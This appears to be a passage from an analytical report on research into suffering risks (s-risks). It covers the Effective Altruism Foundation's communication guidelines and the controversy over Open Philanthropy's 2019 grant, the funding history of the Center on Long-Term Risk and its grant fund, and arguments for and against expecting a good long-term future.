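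The endorsements make the 80,000 Hours assessment of s-risks harder to interpret. By July 2019, 80,000 Hours had agreed to write about s-risks with suffering-focused readers in mind, and a manager at EAF reported that EAF had already given input on some of its key content. What 80,000 Hours has since written about flawed futures may partly reflect that agreement, so it is weaker evidence that 80,000 Hours reached the same view independently.

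### What Knutsson documented

EAF and Beckstead at first shared the guidelines privately, and both told readers to ask permission before passing them on. Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and a former researcher at FRI, EAF's research arm, described the guidelines publicly in October 2019. Knutsson (2019) accused the people involved of coordinating behind the scenes to discourage pessimistic views about ethics and the future at the same time as the $1 million grant was made. He asked whether the grant had partly served to silence those views.

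Knutsson had a personal stake, because EAF's guidelines link to his paper *The World Destruction Argument* beside their advice on risky content, apparently as an example of such content. The paper discusses the common objection that negative utilitarians, who hold that what matters is reducing suffering, ought to favour destroying the world. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings.

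The best-supported part of the charge rests on messages that Knutsson quotes or describes. On 18 July 2019 Stefan Torges, then co-executive director of EAF, sent him both guidelines and called them a "coordinated effort". Torges conceded that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He thought this was worthwhile because more widely read texts would take EAF's perspective into account, and he mentioned Ord's forthcoming book on existential risk, which EAF had been able to comment on.

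On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. The same day Torges asked whether he could tell Beckstead that Knutsson did not feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, and mentioned similar reservations at GPI. Three days later Knutsson asked EAF to remove him from the FRI website.

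Jonas Vollmer, another manager at EAF, told Knutsson about speaking with someone who was about to post on the EA Forum about replacing people with happier ones. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. This suggests that EAF was willing to discourage public discussion of a published philosophical argument because of how someone described it. The person published the post in September 2019, and it quoted Knutsson's paper.

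Beckstead contributed examples to the section on violence in EAF's guidelines. Under that section, for instance, robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause is a clear violation, but lying to donors does not count as one because it is not violent. Beckstead's own guidelines contain nearly the same section. Open Philanthropy was at least partly involved in his guidelines, since he directed requests to share them to an Open Philanthropy email address and listed Open Philanthropy among the endorsers.

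### What he inferred, and what nobody would answer

The most serious claims have weaker support. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written the guidelines. He also gathered from conversation that Beckstead was involved in the part that discourages writing about a negative future, and that the guidelines were binding for anyone EAF employed or funded. He says someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them. He does not quote any of these conversations, and he says only that the grant might have depended on the guidelines.

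Knutsson labeled most of this as his impression and wrote that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay. He did not accuse anyone at EAF of malicious intentions. He also corrected an unrelated claim in the essay because he had read too much into a private message, which is a reason for some caution about the conversations he reports from memory.

His account of the motives is a guess. He doubted that fear of violence was the only motive, since Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had themselves promoted moral views that can be used to justify killing. He suspected that Beckstead might have seen the grant as a chance to spread his own ethical views and suppress competing ones. Beckstead did have a position in the dispute, since he argues in his thesis that the future has astronomically great expected value if humanity may survive for millions of years.

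The guidelines partly address the point about violence. Beckstead warned his own side that naive consequentialism can cause direct harm, and recommended articles that argue against it. He did not single out pessimists in that warning. But he did not ask optimists to say less about how good the future might be, even though a fanatic could also do terrible things to protect a future full of happy people.

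After publishing the essay, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had been explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines, whether anyone had told EAF that writing them would make a grant larger or more likely, and whether Beckstead had acted for Open Philanthropy or as a private person. According to correspondence Knutsson (2019) posted in November, a communications officer replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public explanation of the grant. Knutsson asked again and got the same answer.

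EAF was no more forthcoming. According to Knutsson's (2019) summary of the exchange, Torges first told him that he could not share further information and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no reply by the end of the month. Knutsson summarised the replies from EAF and Open Philanthropy instead of quoting them because neither had given him permission to share them.

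Open Philanthropy's refusal to answer does not amount to admitting a secret condition. Funders often decline to discuss individual grants, and they were unlikely to welcome questions from a critic who had already published his accusations. But Open Philanthropy's website called openness a core value at the time, and it could easily have answered no to the question about conditions if that was true.

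The grant and the guidelines were very likely linked, and EAF did not deny it. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to encourage approaches that stress shared objectives. EAF had just produced guidelines that did so, with help from one of the grant's investigators, and *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* cited the grant when predicting that the guidelines would interest major funders. The public evidence doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy demanded the guidelines or simply approved of them. It is ordinary for a funder to support a charity partly because the charity has changed its approach, but more troubling for it to make the money depend on what independent academics are encouraged to publish.

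### EAF's account, and the complaint about a lopsided trade

EAF gave its own account in its plans for 2020, without naming Knutsson. It said that until 2018 people concerned with existential risks and people concerned with s-risks had worked together very little, although their philosophical views and interest in AI overlapped. EAF thought its research got less attention as a result. It had repeatedly asked people concerned with existential risks for feedback and, partly in response, decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. If this account is accurate, EAF was already moving in Open Philanthropy's direction before the grant.

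*Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* presents the guidelines as the next step. EAF expected Beckstead's guidelines to bring more outside experts to its workshops and get s-risks better represented in popular writing on effective altruism. It felt responsible for using its own guidelines to ensure that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its work would also share its commitment against violence. In May 2019, EAF had hosted a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 researchers, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI. Torges wrote that Beckstead had invited a number of people to a retreat EAF hosted that month, which was probably the same event. His invitations benefited a small group that wanted influence over AI research.

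EAF also admitted that it had not asked for feedback on the guidelines systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, EAF delayed publication partly because it was waiting to hear whether the people and organisations that supported Beckstead's guidelines wanted to publish them. EAF then released both sets of guidelines.

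A commenter on the EA Forum thought the trade was one-sided. The commenter argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally should already regard astronomical suffering as terrible, so mentioning it is a small concession for them. In return for this and the grant money, EAF had to emphasise moral uncertainty and cite arguments against its own moral views. The commenter also asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned specific suffering-focused positions, such as negative utilitarianism or the view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good.

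They do not mention either. The closest thing is a request to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that creating many happy future generations is very valuable. Beckstead also asked writers to familiarise themselves with suffering-focused perspectives and listed four texts that EAF recommended. He did not ask them to present the best arguments for those views, though EAF asked its own side to do this for opposing views.

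EAF replied that the two sets were fairly similar, since both recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to the other side while staying honest. It thought balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism anyway, but was less sure about people outside the movement. It added that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter accepted some of this and said the arrangement might be fair, since someone who expects great happiness to outweigh the suffering would not normally write much about s-risks and makes a real concession by doing so.

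The trade was good for EAF if it wanted researchers and policymakers to reduce s-risks, because it gained a lot from access to laboratories, funders and popular books and lost little by dropping arguments about whether the future is bad overall. But EAF gave up much of its purpose if it wanted more people to adopt suffering-focused ethics. The commenter suggested that separate groups might do the two jobs, and CLR and CRS have since divided the work in roughly that way.

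The commenter also asked whether the guidelines would discourage someone from arguing that other causes deserve more attention than extinction. EAF thought that would be fine. It was more doubtful about advocating voluntary human extinction, which it said "might inspire riskier content", depending on the framing. EAF was thus uneasy about some entirely peaceful arguments, so Knutsson's complaint about suppressed ideas has some force even if the grant had no conditions.

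### What happened to the guidelines

EAF revised its text before publishing it. Knutsson saw a version in July 2019 and later obtained one dated 10 September. He gathered that EAF had made changes after he objected, and may have softened the language. He asked whether EAF had told writers in the earlier version to "strongly consider" citing certain works, but Torges did not say. In the September summary, EAF told writers to "discuss" practical measures against s-risks rather than dwell on why the future might turn out badly. In the public version, it only asks them to "consider discussing" such measures.

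In December 2019, EAF promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and said that in the worst case it might discontinue them. By then it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which put off the evaluation by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* reported that CLR had talked to Open Philanthropy staff and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. CLR had not been able to spend as much time on the question as it wanted, and planned a more thorough effort that year.

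The extension shows that the guidelines outlasted the two-year grant and that Open Philanthropy was still involved in the arrangement in 2021, though CLR did not say what Open Philanthropy's staff had advised. It is unclear whether the commitment continued after 2022.

CLR remained cautious about publicity in other ways. In the same report, it said that drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful, and that much of its research therefore remained unpublished. It acknowledged that this made an informative public review of its progress difficult. Outsiders have so little evidence to judge partly because CLR shared Open Philanthropy's worry about careless communication and acted on it.

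## Who else outside the field has funded or reviewed the work?

Among outside funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has the clearest record of supporting s-risk work since 2019. It had given the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) more than $1.2 million by June 2022, which was more than Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant, and it recommended another $200,000 in 2025. It is much less clear whether Open Philanthropy has given CLR anything since 2019. The largest donor to related subjects is a Swiss foundation with close ties to CLR, so it is only partly an outsider.

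In October 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed four institutional donors: the Swiss foundation Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. It gave no amounts or dates. Community foundations often pass on money from private donors, so the Irish grant may reflect the judgement of an unnamed donor.

### Open Philanthropy after 2019

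CLR may have listed Open Philanthropy because of the 2019 grant to its parent body, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), or because of a later one. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research and Advocacy (April 2022)* records another $200,000 from Open Philanthropy to EAF. That grant paid for research and advocacy on biosecurity policy in Europe, and CLR had separated from EAF at the end of 2021, so it was not a renewal, though it may look like one in a search by recipient. It is evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with EAF again, but it doesn't indicate whether Open Philanthropy supported work on s-risks.

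CLR seems to have had no large institutional grant lined up for 2023. In its appeal for that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) blamed a shortage of money on unspecified "recent events". It had cut its planned budget by 30%, staff had taken voluntary pay cuts, and even then it had enough money for only six months. It set three fundraising goals:

- $750,000 would extend this to nine months and give CLR time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023.
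- $2.17 million would extend it to twelve months and reverse some of the cuts.
- $3.18 million would extend it to fifteen months and pay for a small expansion of the team.

CLR did not name the funder it had in mind. If $750,000 would pay for three extra months, CLR's costs were roughly $250,000 a month, so one year's funding from a grant like the one in 2019 would have covered about two months.

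Open Philanthropy knew about CLR's work. CLR gave talks there and at 80,000 Hours and OpenAI in 2020, and its researchers later discussed decision theory with Open Philanthropy staff. If Open Philanthropy made no further grant, it was probably not because it didn't know about the work.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund arrived at $200,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave no reason for the 2025 recommendation, but it published the numbers behind the decision. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the round distributed money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, with advice from twelve evaluators. Six worked in a Main Track, three in a Fairness Track and three in a Freedom Track. For each applicant, the evaluators estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at different levels of funding, then revised their estimates after talking to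 each other. Tallinn used similar estimates to decide how far to rely on each evaluator, and he could adjust the final sums. The fund also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's estimates with equal weight.

The Freedom Track recommended $83,000 for CLR, and the other two tracks recommended nothing. The artificial evaluator recommended $117,000, which was 3.3% of the $3.58 million it had to distribute. The twelve real evaluators gave CLR less than 0.3% of their money.

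For example, suppose three evaluators can each fund one group. Each scores a different favourite 10, the other two favourites 0, and a fourth group 6. Everyone funds their favourite, so the fourth group gets nothing. But its average score is 6 and each favourite's is 3.3, so the artificial evaluator, which uses the averages, funds the fourth group first. CLR's result looks like that of a group that several evaluators thought fairly good and few thought among the best, though one very enthusiastic evaluator would also have raised its average.

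The fund reported the sums by track, so readers cannot tell who supported CLR. Two of the three Freedom Track evaluators, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed to be named.

CLR's share was about 0.6% of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in the round. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group, got $1,607,000. But CLR's money was for general support, so it could fund any of CLR's work, including research that it would be hard to persuade a funder to support as a project. The fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants. It did not list the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) as a recipient.

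### One round of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was a natural place for s-risk researchers to apply, since it funded small projects and individual researchers concerned with the far future. Its payout report, *May 2021* (EA Funds, 2021), lists 27 grants totaling $1,650,795 made since November 2020. Neither CLR nor CRS is among the named recipients.

This is weak evidence of the fund's opinion, because it covers one round and most of the money went to individuals, students and small projects. The fund did support some research organisations, including $70,000 for Rethink Priorities and $48,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so a grant to CLR would have fit the round. Two recipients were anonymous, but the fund's descriptions of their work (learning from human preferences and AI forecasting) do not suggest a focus on s-risks. The fund also referred two grants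 worth $120,000 to private donors, who did not have to report them.

When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, 2020) posted its plans for 2021, a reader asked whether the Long-Term Future Fund supported it and, if not, why. The archived thread contains no answer. EA Funds has since replaced that fund with a Transformative AI Fund, according to its post *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Judging by the new fund's name, CLR's experiments on language models might suit it.

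### A large donor close to the field

Macroscopic Ventures has far more money than CLR and shares many of its concerns. It is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). It took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of about $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. A newer version of the entry, EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, puts the foundation's 2025 grants at around $30 million. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a listing on a nonprofit jobs site, the foundation says it spends up to $100 million a year, but that figure includes investments.

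Macroscopic Ventures wants to prevent conflict involving AI, keep malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improve the welfare of AI systems. All three are standard concerns of s-risk researchers, though the EA Forum entry describes the first two as ways to reduce existential risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began advising the foundation, then called CERR, in 2021. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists this advice among its contributions to the growth of cooperative AI.

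The money that followed was very large for the s-risk field. In May 2021 CERR committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), about fifteen times CLR's 2020 budget. In September it committed $3 million to help set up a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

Its support for CLR has been more limited. At the end of 2020, CLR was glad that CERR had agreed to contribute roughly its "fair share", a phrase donors use when they expect others to pay too. CLR said this would not cover all of its expenses. Its reserves had fallen significantly that year, and it was asking the public for donations.

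Five years later, CLR was still asking for donations. The $400,000 it wanted for 2026 was a little over 1% of what Macroscopic Ventures gave away in 2025, so the foundation could easily have paid the whole amount. Perhaps the foundation already pays a large part of CLR's costs and wants other donors to share them, or perhaps it thinks additional money would do more good elsewhere. It is hard to tell which, because CLR does not publish how much it receives from the foundation. Either way, outsiders' rejection of CLR's priorities does not fully explain its small size.

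### Support under another name

Some funders have paid for research by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as part of a better-known subject. CLR reported in 2025 that the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute had given grants for its work on spitefulness in AI models. CLR is studying whether a model trained on zero-sum games learns to be spiteful in other situations. A spiteful AI worries people concerned about s-risks because it might harm others even when that also harms itself. A funder who doesn't share that concern can still want the experiments, because a spiteful AI would be bad at cooperating.

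These grants are only partly independent evidence. CAIF makes its own decisions, so its grant is some independent evidence, but much of its money comes from a foundation that CLR advised. CLR mentions no such link to the Foresight Institute.

Research on AI systems that might be able to suffer has attracted similar support. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund invited applications for research or public education on whether AI systems might be conscious or have moral status, through Longview's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. An s-risk researcher could reasonably apply without defending any claim about astronomical suffering, because the funders say they are interested in the chance that AI models could soon be sentient.

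The table brings together the grants and near misses.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient and purpose | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | July 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | EAF, operations and some research | Encouraging work on shared objectives, despite ambivalence |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2022 | $200,000 | EAF, European biosecurity policy | Part of its biosecurity programme; not s-risk money |
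| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By June 2022 | More than $1.2 million | CLR | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $200,000 recommended | CLR, general support | None, only the evaluators' sums |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Round ending April 2021 | Nothing to CLR or CRS by name | – | – |
| Macroscopic Ventures (as CERR) | Commitment reported in 2020 | Undisclosed | CLR | Unknown, apart from the "fair share" CLR mentioned |
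| CAIF and Foresight Institute | By 2025 | Undisclosed | CLR, research on spiteful AI | Unknown |
| Community Foundation Ireland | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | CLR | Unknown |

### The money the field controls

People who put s-risks first also have a small fund of their own. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026, from $1,300 for research on why AI models become misaligned to $251,060 for the University of Michigan. Ten were for $5,000 or less. With pounds and euros converted at rough rates, the grants total about $1.6 million over seven and a half years, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in a single round in 2021.

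CLR's giving has nearly stopped. The 20 grants that began between 2018 and 2021 came to about $1.16 million, counting later renewals, and the 23 from 2022 to 2024 came to roughly $460,000. CLR has listed three since then, worth about $8,000 together. It does not explain the fall. It may have less money to give or fewer good applicants, and it has said that staff departures in 2024 and 2025 disrupted its other work with the community.

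Three managers decide on the fund's grants by simple majority: Stefan Torges, CLR's former director of operations; Tobias Baumann, who co-founded CRS; and Emery Cooper, a former CLR researcher who moved to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that CERR helped to set up. Because of the conflict of interest, the managers cannot fund CLR itself.

The fund mostly invests in people. Twelve of its grants paid for university study, four released academics from teaching and five helped people with their careers. One of the five paid a consultant to help Winston Oswald-Drummond get into a better university, because the managers thought he was strongly committed to CLR's mission. Several grantees later worked at CLR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosophy student whom the fund freed from teaching in 2018, joined CLR's staff in 2020 and left for OpenAI in 2022. Anthony DiGiovanni, who received $83,343 over three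 semesters from 2020, was in CLR's research group by 2022. Niels Warncke received a small grant in 2024 for a project with CLR staff and was leading CLR's empirical research in 2025. This is a sensible way for a tiny field to find staff, and it is probably the fund's most visible result.

The managers were often candid about their doubts. They disagreed about the Michigan grant, which paid for tools to study how artificial agents bargain, but decided it was "a bet worth taking". In 2019 four people asked for $75,000 to model how rivals might avoid a race to build powerful AI. One outside reviewer reached a tentative negative conclusion and another doubted the method, so the managers gave $20,000, mainly as an investment in the applicants' careers. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $66,000 for a group called Modeling Cooperation, which was also the title of the 2019 grant,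 so the team seems to have kept going.

The managers gave the Wild Animal Initiative $39,200 partly because they had so much funding available at the time. They did not think that wild animal welfare research contributed to their main priorities, and they said they might not make any further grants in that area. The grant therefore does not show that the field considered this research one of the best ways to reduce s-risks.

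The hourly cost of the larger scholarships can be compared with what an outside funder would pay. Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in 2021 that he would be very excited to pay $50 for an extra hour of work from a typical junior AI safety researcher. He would weakly favour paying $100 and lean against $200. DiGiovanni's first grant was $36,081, and he estimated that it freed about 225 hours, which works out at $160 an hour. Gleave would probably have been undecided about that, although he added that a researcher's record could change his price fourfold in either direction. The CLR Fund's grant to Rory Svarc, an economics student, looks much cheaper. Svarc expected $28,528 to free 45 hours a week, and even if that had lasted only 20 weeks, the cost would have been about $32 an hour. Neither calculation accounts for the quality of the research.

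The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave reasons for all 20 grants up to the end of 2021 and for none of the 26 since. In an earlier version of *CLR Fund*, it promised write-ups of the 2022 grants and reported eight grants worth $132,500 for 2023. The current list dates only five grants to 2023, though CLR may have merged some or changed how it dates them. These are minor faults for a small charity, but CLR, like some outside funders, has given money to this field without saying why.

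### Reviews by people outside the organisations

Giving What We Can, which helps people give to effective charities, accepts donations for the CLR Fund but has not assessed it. In April 2025, Giving What We Can's *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* included no information about cost-effectiveness beyond the judgement that the fund works in "a high-impact cause area" and takes "a reasonably promising approach". Giving What We Can leaves evaluation to specialist charity evaluators and warns donors that it may lack information that exists elsewhere. The listing is a sign that the fund passed a basic check, but it is not a recommendation.

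CLR collected more personal opinions for its 2023 appeal. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and thought CLR occasionally made "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have endorsed it more strongly if it had put less effort into what seemed to him "obvious dead-ends", but he didn't say which projects he meant. He considered any progress in the area praiseworthy because nobody else was trying.

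Soares's opinion is probably the most useful of the group. He works on a neighbouring problem, had never been a colleague as far as CLR says, and included a serious criticism in a fundraising text. CLR printed the criticism without answering it. However, part of his praise is for attempting the job, and a donor would still need to know how much progress another $100,000 might bring.

He had a chance to act on his opinion in 2025, when he was one of the six Main Track evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that track recommended nothing for CLR. He may still have valued CLR but ranked other groups higher, or he may have had little influence over the track's total.

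Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was more positive. He thought CLR's focus areas seemed the most important for reducing future suffering, and that it had shown competence at producing new knowledge in them. He did not compare that goal with preventing extinction, as a funder of many causes would have to. He was writing as an individual, so his praise doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had become less ambivalent.

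The other two reviewers had both spent time at CLR. Kokotajlo, who had recently left for OpenAI, claimed that the best thinking on s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR. Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities had been a summer fellow in 2020 and used some of CLR's methods when he designed another fellowship. His review is good evidence about CLR's training, but he said little about its research results.

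CLR chose these testimonials for a fundraising appeal, so they can't represent what informed outsiders think on average. In the same post, it admitted that its series of articles on when technical work can reduce conflict between AI systems "didn't get much engagement", and that it had not shared most of that year's conflict research with the people it wanted to reach. A CLR researcher's study of alien civilisations was more successful. S. Jay Olson, who works on the subject, cited it and called it "fascinating and complete". The study was only indirectly about s-risks, as CLR wanted to know whether its work on conflict should allow for aliens.

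At the end of 2020, CLR planned to ask outside experts about the quality and impact of its work, possibly through surveys, interviews and detailed assessments of particular papers. In the 2023 appeal, it described the more ordinary practice of submitting articles to journals and conferences and asking other researchers to comment on drafts. Those comments help authors improve a paper, but donors do not see them. Publishing even a few critical assessments would have helped outsiders more than publishing more testimonials.

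One potential donor asked whether a $1,000 donation would be wasted if CLR missed its fundraising goal. CLR replied that this would happen only if it became insolvent in the short term, which it considered very unlikely. Otherwise, the donation would at least delay staff cuts. This is a reasonable answer about CLR's survival, but a donor might still ask whether its research justifies the funding.

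### What a missing grant can mean

These funders' published lists name only grant recipients, so a group missing from a list may have been rejected or may never have applied. CLR and CRS have good reasons not to apply to every funder, since applications take staff time and CLR has been short of staff for much of its history.

Funders also hold back when they expect someone else to pay. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded $200,000 to a new AI safety laboratory at Cambridge, but arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any grant the Survival and Flourishing Fund made to the laboratory. Gleave often hesitated to fund doctoral students for a related reason. The strongest candidates usually find money elsewhere, so a small fund's applicants are disproportionately people whom others have turned down. A funder who knew that Macroscopic Ventures supported CLR might conclude that CLR did not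 need more money, or might wonder why such a sympathetic donor was leaving a funding gap.

Finally, funders may have supported the work under another name, as with CAIF's grant. A search for "s-risk" in a list of grants would miss that one and most of the CLR Fund's own grants, which are for subjects such as bargaining, decision theory and machine learning. Counting only explicit s-risk grants therefore underestimates support for the research, but counting every grant for cooperative AI would badly overestimate it, since most people in that field are not trying to prevent astronomical suffering.

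The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported CLR repeatedly, and other funders have paid for particular projects, so outsiders have not generally refused to fund it. The Long-Term Future Fund made no grant to CLR in 2021, which could be because it rejected an application, CLR didn't apply, or the fund deferred to other donors. The same explanations are possible for Open Philanthropy after 2019, if it made no further grants to CLR.

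There is even less evidence about CRS. It is missing from the 2021 and 2025 rounds and from CLR's list of 46 grants, though Baumann's position as a manager could easily explain its absence from that list. There is no evidence that any funder turned it down. CRS probably finds it harder than CLR to get funding for its work as something other than s-risk research, because many funders who have never thought about s-risks are interested in bargaining between AI systems, while far fewer are interested in the ethical case for prioritizing suffering.

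## Do outsiders rank it low because they think it unlikely, or because of their moral views?

80,000 Hours gives low probability as one of its reasons. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is "part of why we focus more on the latter". In 2019, Open Philanthropy called the Effective Altruism Foundation's work speculative but did not otherwise discuss probability, and it put more emphasis on the foundation's suffering-focused outlook. Forum writers give both reasons, and often a third, that nobody knows how to improve the far future. Probability and moral outlook are also hard to separate, because estimating how likely an outcome worse than extinction is requires first deciding how much suffering makes a future that bad.

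### Why the future might be good

80,000 Hours suggests two reasons why s-risks may be too unlikely to deserve much attention. People may have strong incentives to prevent them, and agents generally seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. It calls this a "deep asymmetry", but presents both reasons tentatively and adds that it is unclear whether life has continually improved over history.

In the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) 2019 guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues referred writers to essays by Paul Christiano, Ben West and Carl Shulman for fuller versions of the optimistic case.

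In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) describes how someone talked him out of pessimism in 2014. He had been reasoning from factory farming. About 320 million Americans were killing ten billion farmed land animals a year, or 31 each, and technology had made the animals' lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside so the birds would get enough vitamin D. Synthetic vitamin D let farmers keep them indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them so densely that each had a space about two thirds the size of a sheet of paper. If the trend continued, more technology would mean more suffering.

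His companion replied that people are "generally not evil, just lazy". They cause suffering when it is a by-product of the easiest way to get what they want, and technology changes what is easiest. Cars and trucks replaced the horses and mules that people used to beat. Meat grown without a conscious animal should eventually be cheaper than chicken, and robots that feel nothing could harvest cocoa instead of slaves. People will also make small sacrifices to reduce suffering. Some pay more for slave-free chocolate, while no comparable group pays more for chocolate that slaves produced. As kindness becomes easier, people should act kindly more often. West concluded that the burden of proof is on people who expect a bad future, though he did not claim to have refuted concerns about s-risks.

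Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separates two routes to a good future in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). People may want good lives for themselves and bargain to get them, or altruists may use their influence to improve the world. The difference matters for suffering risks because bargaining protects only those who can take part. Chickens cannot bargain, and neither could a simulated person whose owner controls the computer, so both would have to rely on the altruists.

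In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman considers a civilisation that settles the galaxy and builds some computers purely to feel pleasure, or purely to feel pain. These machines would matter so much more than ordinary human and animal life that the total would be roughly:

(expected energy used for pleasure × pleasure per unit of energy) − (expected energy used for pain × pain per unit of energy)

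Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a fatal injury reduces an animal's chances of reproducing more than any one meal can increase them. Engineers would not have to build this asymmetry into machines. Shulman assumed by default that machines could produce pleasure and pain equally efficiently, in which case the balance depends on whether people build more machines that feel pleasure or more that feel pain. Most people would presumably rather create pleasure.

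### Why it might not

Factory farming and slavery, which 80,000 Hours also cites as precedents, fit West's account fairly well, since few farmers or slave owners wanted suffering for its own sake. But a commenter on his essay thought "greedy" was a better word than "lazy", because it took work to rebuild chicken housing so that each bird had less space. Unlike lazy people, who stop when they have enough, greedy people keep exploiting the animals for as long as it is profitable.

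The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the most efficient solutions do not involve suffering. Simulating a world full of conscious characters might be the easiest way to make a realistic historical game, and the owner of a digital mind might find that punishment motivates it. One commenter suggested that suffering might be tied to learning. West would have found that surprising, but he agreed that it would weaken his case. Suffering might also come from good intentions, for example if nature lovers took wild animals to other planets.

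Even if West is right about the trend, total suffering could grow. Suppose suffering falls from 10% of all experience to 0.1%, while the population grows a millionfold. Total suffering is then 10,000 times larger. When a commenter made this point, West changed his conclusion from less suffering to less *net* suffering. Such a future could be very good on balance and still be an s-risk in the broad sense, which depends only on the total.

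One reader objected that history is full of unnecessary sadism, such as torture for religious reasons. West thought a desire for power explained most of it better. He may be right, but that is only partly reassuring, because people who want power will use torture if it works. His best reply was that things could go badly, but that it would take effort.

80,000 Hours mentions a more general reason for pessimism in a footnote, which is that bad futures are less complex than good ones. It cites Anthony DiGiovanni, whose work the CLR Fund had supported. Extreme and widespread suffering seems bad on many moral views, while a flourishing future may need several things at once, such as happiness, justice and beauty. If a really good future needs five such things and has an 80% chance of getting each, it has only a 33% chance of getting all five, whereas extreme suffering alone is enough to make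 a future terrible.

This is better evidence that people could easily miss the best futures than that the worst ones are likely. People don't choose the future at random, and hardly any of them want a hell, even though random choices would lead to one more often than to a utopia. The argument is stronger where nobody is in control, or where one side in a conflict only needs something simple and horrible to threaten. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much it changed its own estimate.

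In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis complains that effective altruists either take the value of human expansion for granted or look at only a few of the arguments. He compares many arguments on both sides, including progress since the Enlightenment and humans' tendency to want good more than bad. After averaging several sets of estimates and adjusting for other people's opinions, he concludes that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive". He thinks it is low enough to prioritise the quality of the future over its expected population, though he doesn't claim that it is negative.

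*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that people may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good on balance. If that ignorance is severe enough, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. This would weaken the case for most longtermist work but do little to strengthen the case for s-risk research, since people that ignorant about the future would also struggle to know which research helps.

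The optimistic arguments work best against suffering that would occur only if someone wanted it. They are much weaker against suffering that is a by-product, which also has the best historical precedents. A person could reasonably think deliberate hells very unlikely and still expect something like factory farming to happen again on a larger scale.

### How moral views affect the probability

Suppose three people agree on the following invented forecast.

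| Future | Probability | Units of happiness per unit of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50% | 1,000 |
| Good | 30% | 50 |
| Mixed | 15% | 5 |
| Terrible | 5% | 0.5 |

The first person thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering. Only the terrible future is then worse than extinction, so this person puts the probability of such an outcome at 5%. The second requires ten units of happiness, which adds the mixed future and raises the probability to 20%. The third requires 100 and gets 50%. Their answers differ only because they have different values, though they would seem to disagree about the facts.

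80,000 Hours calls such outcomes very unlikely but does not say how it weighs happiness against suffering in making that estimate. It must either weigh them fairly evenly or be very optimistic about how much happiness there will be. Readers with suffering-focused views can't adopt its estimate as it stands, because they could accept the same forecast and still think such outcomes much more likely.

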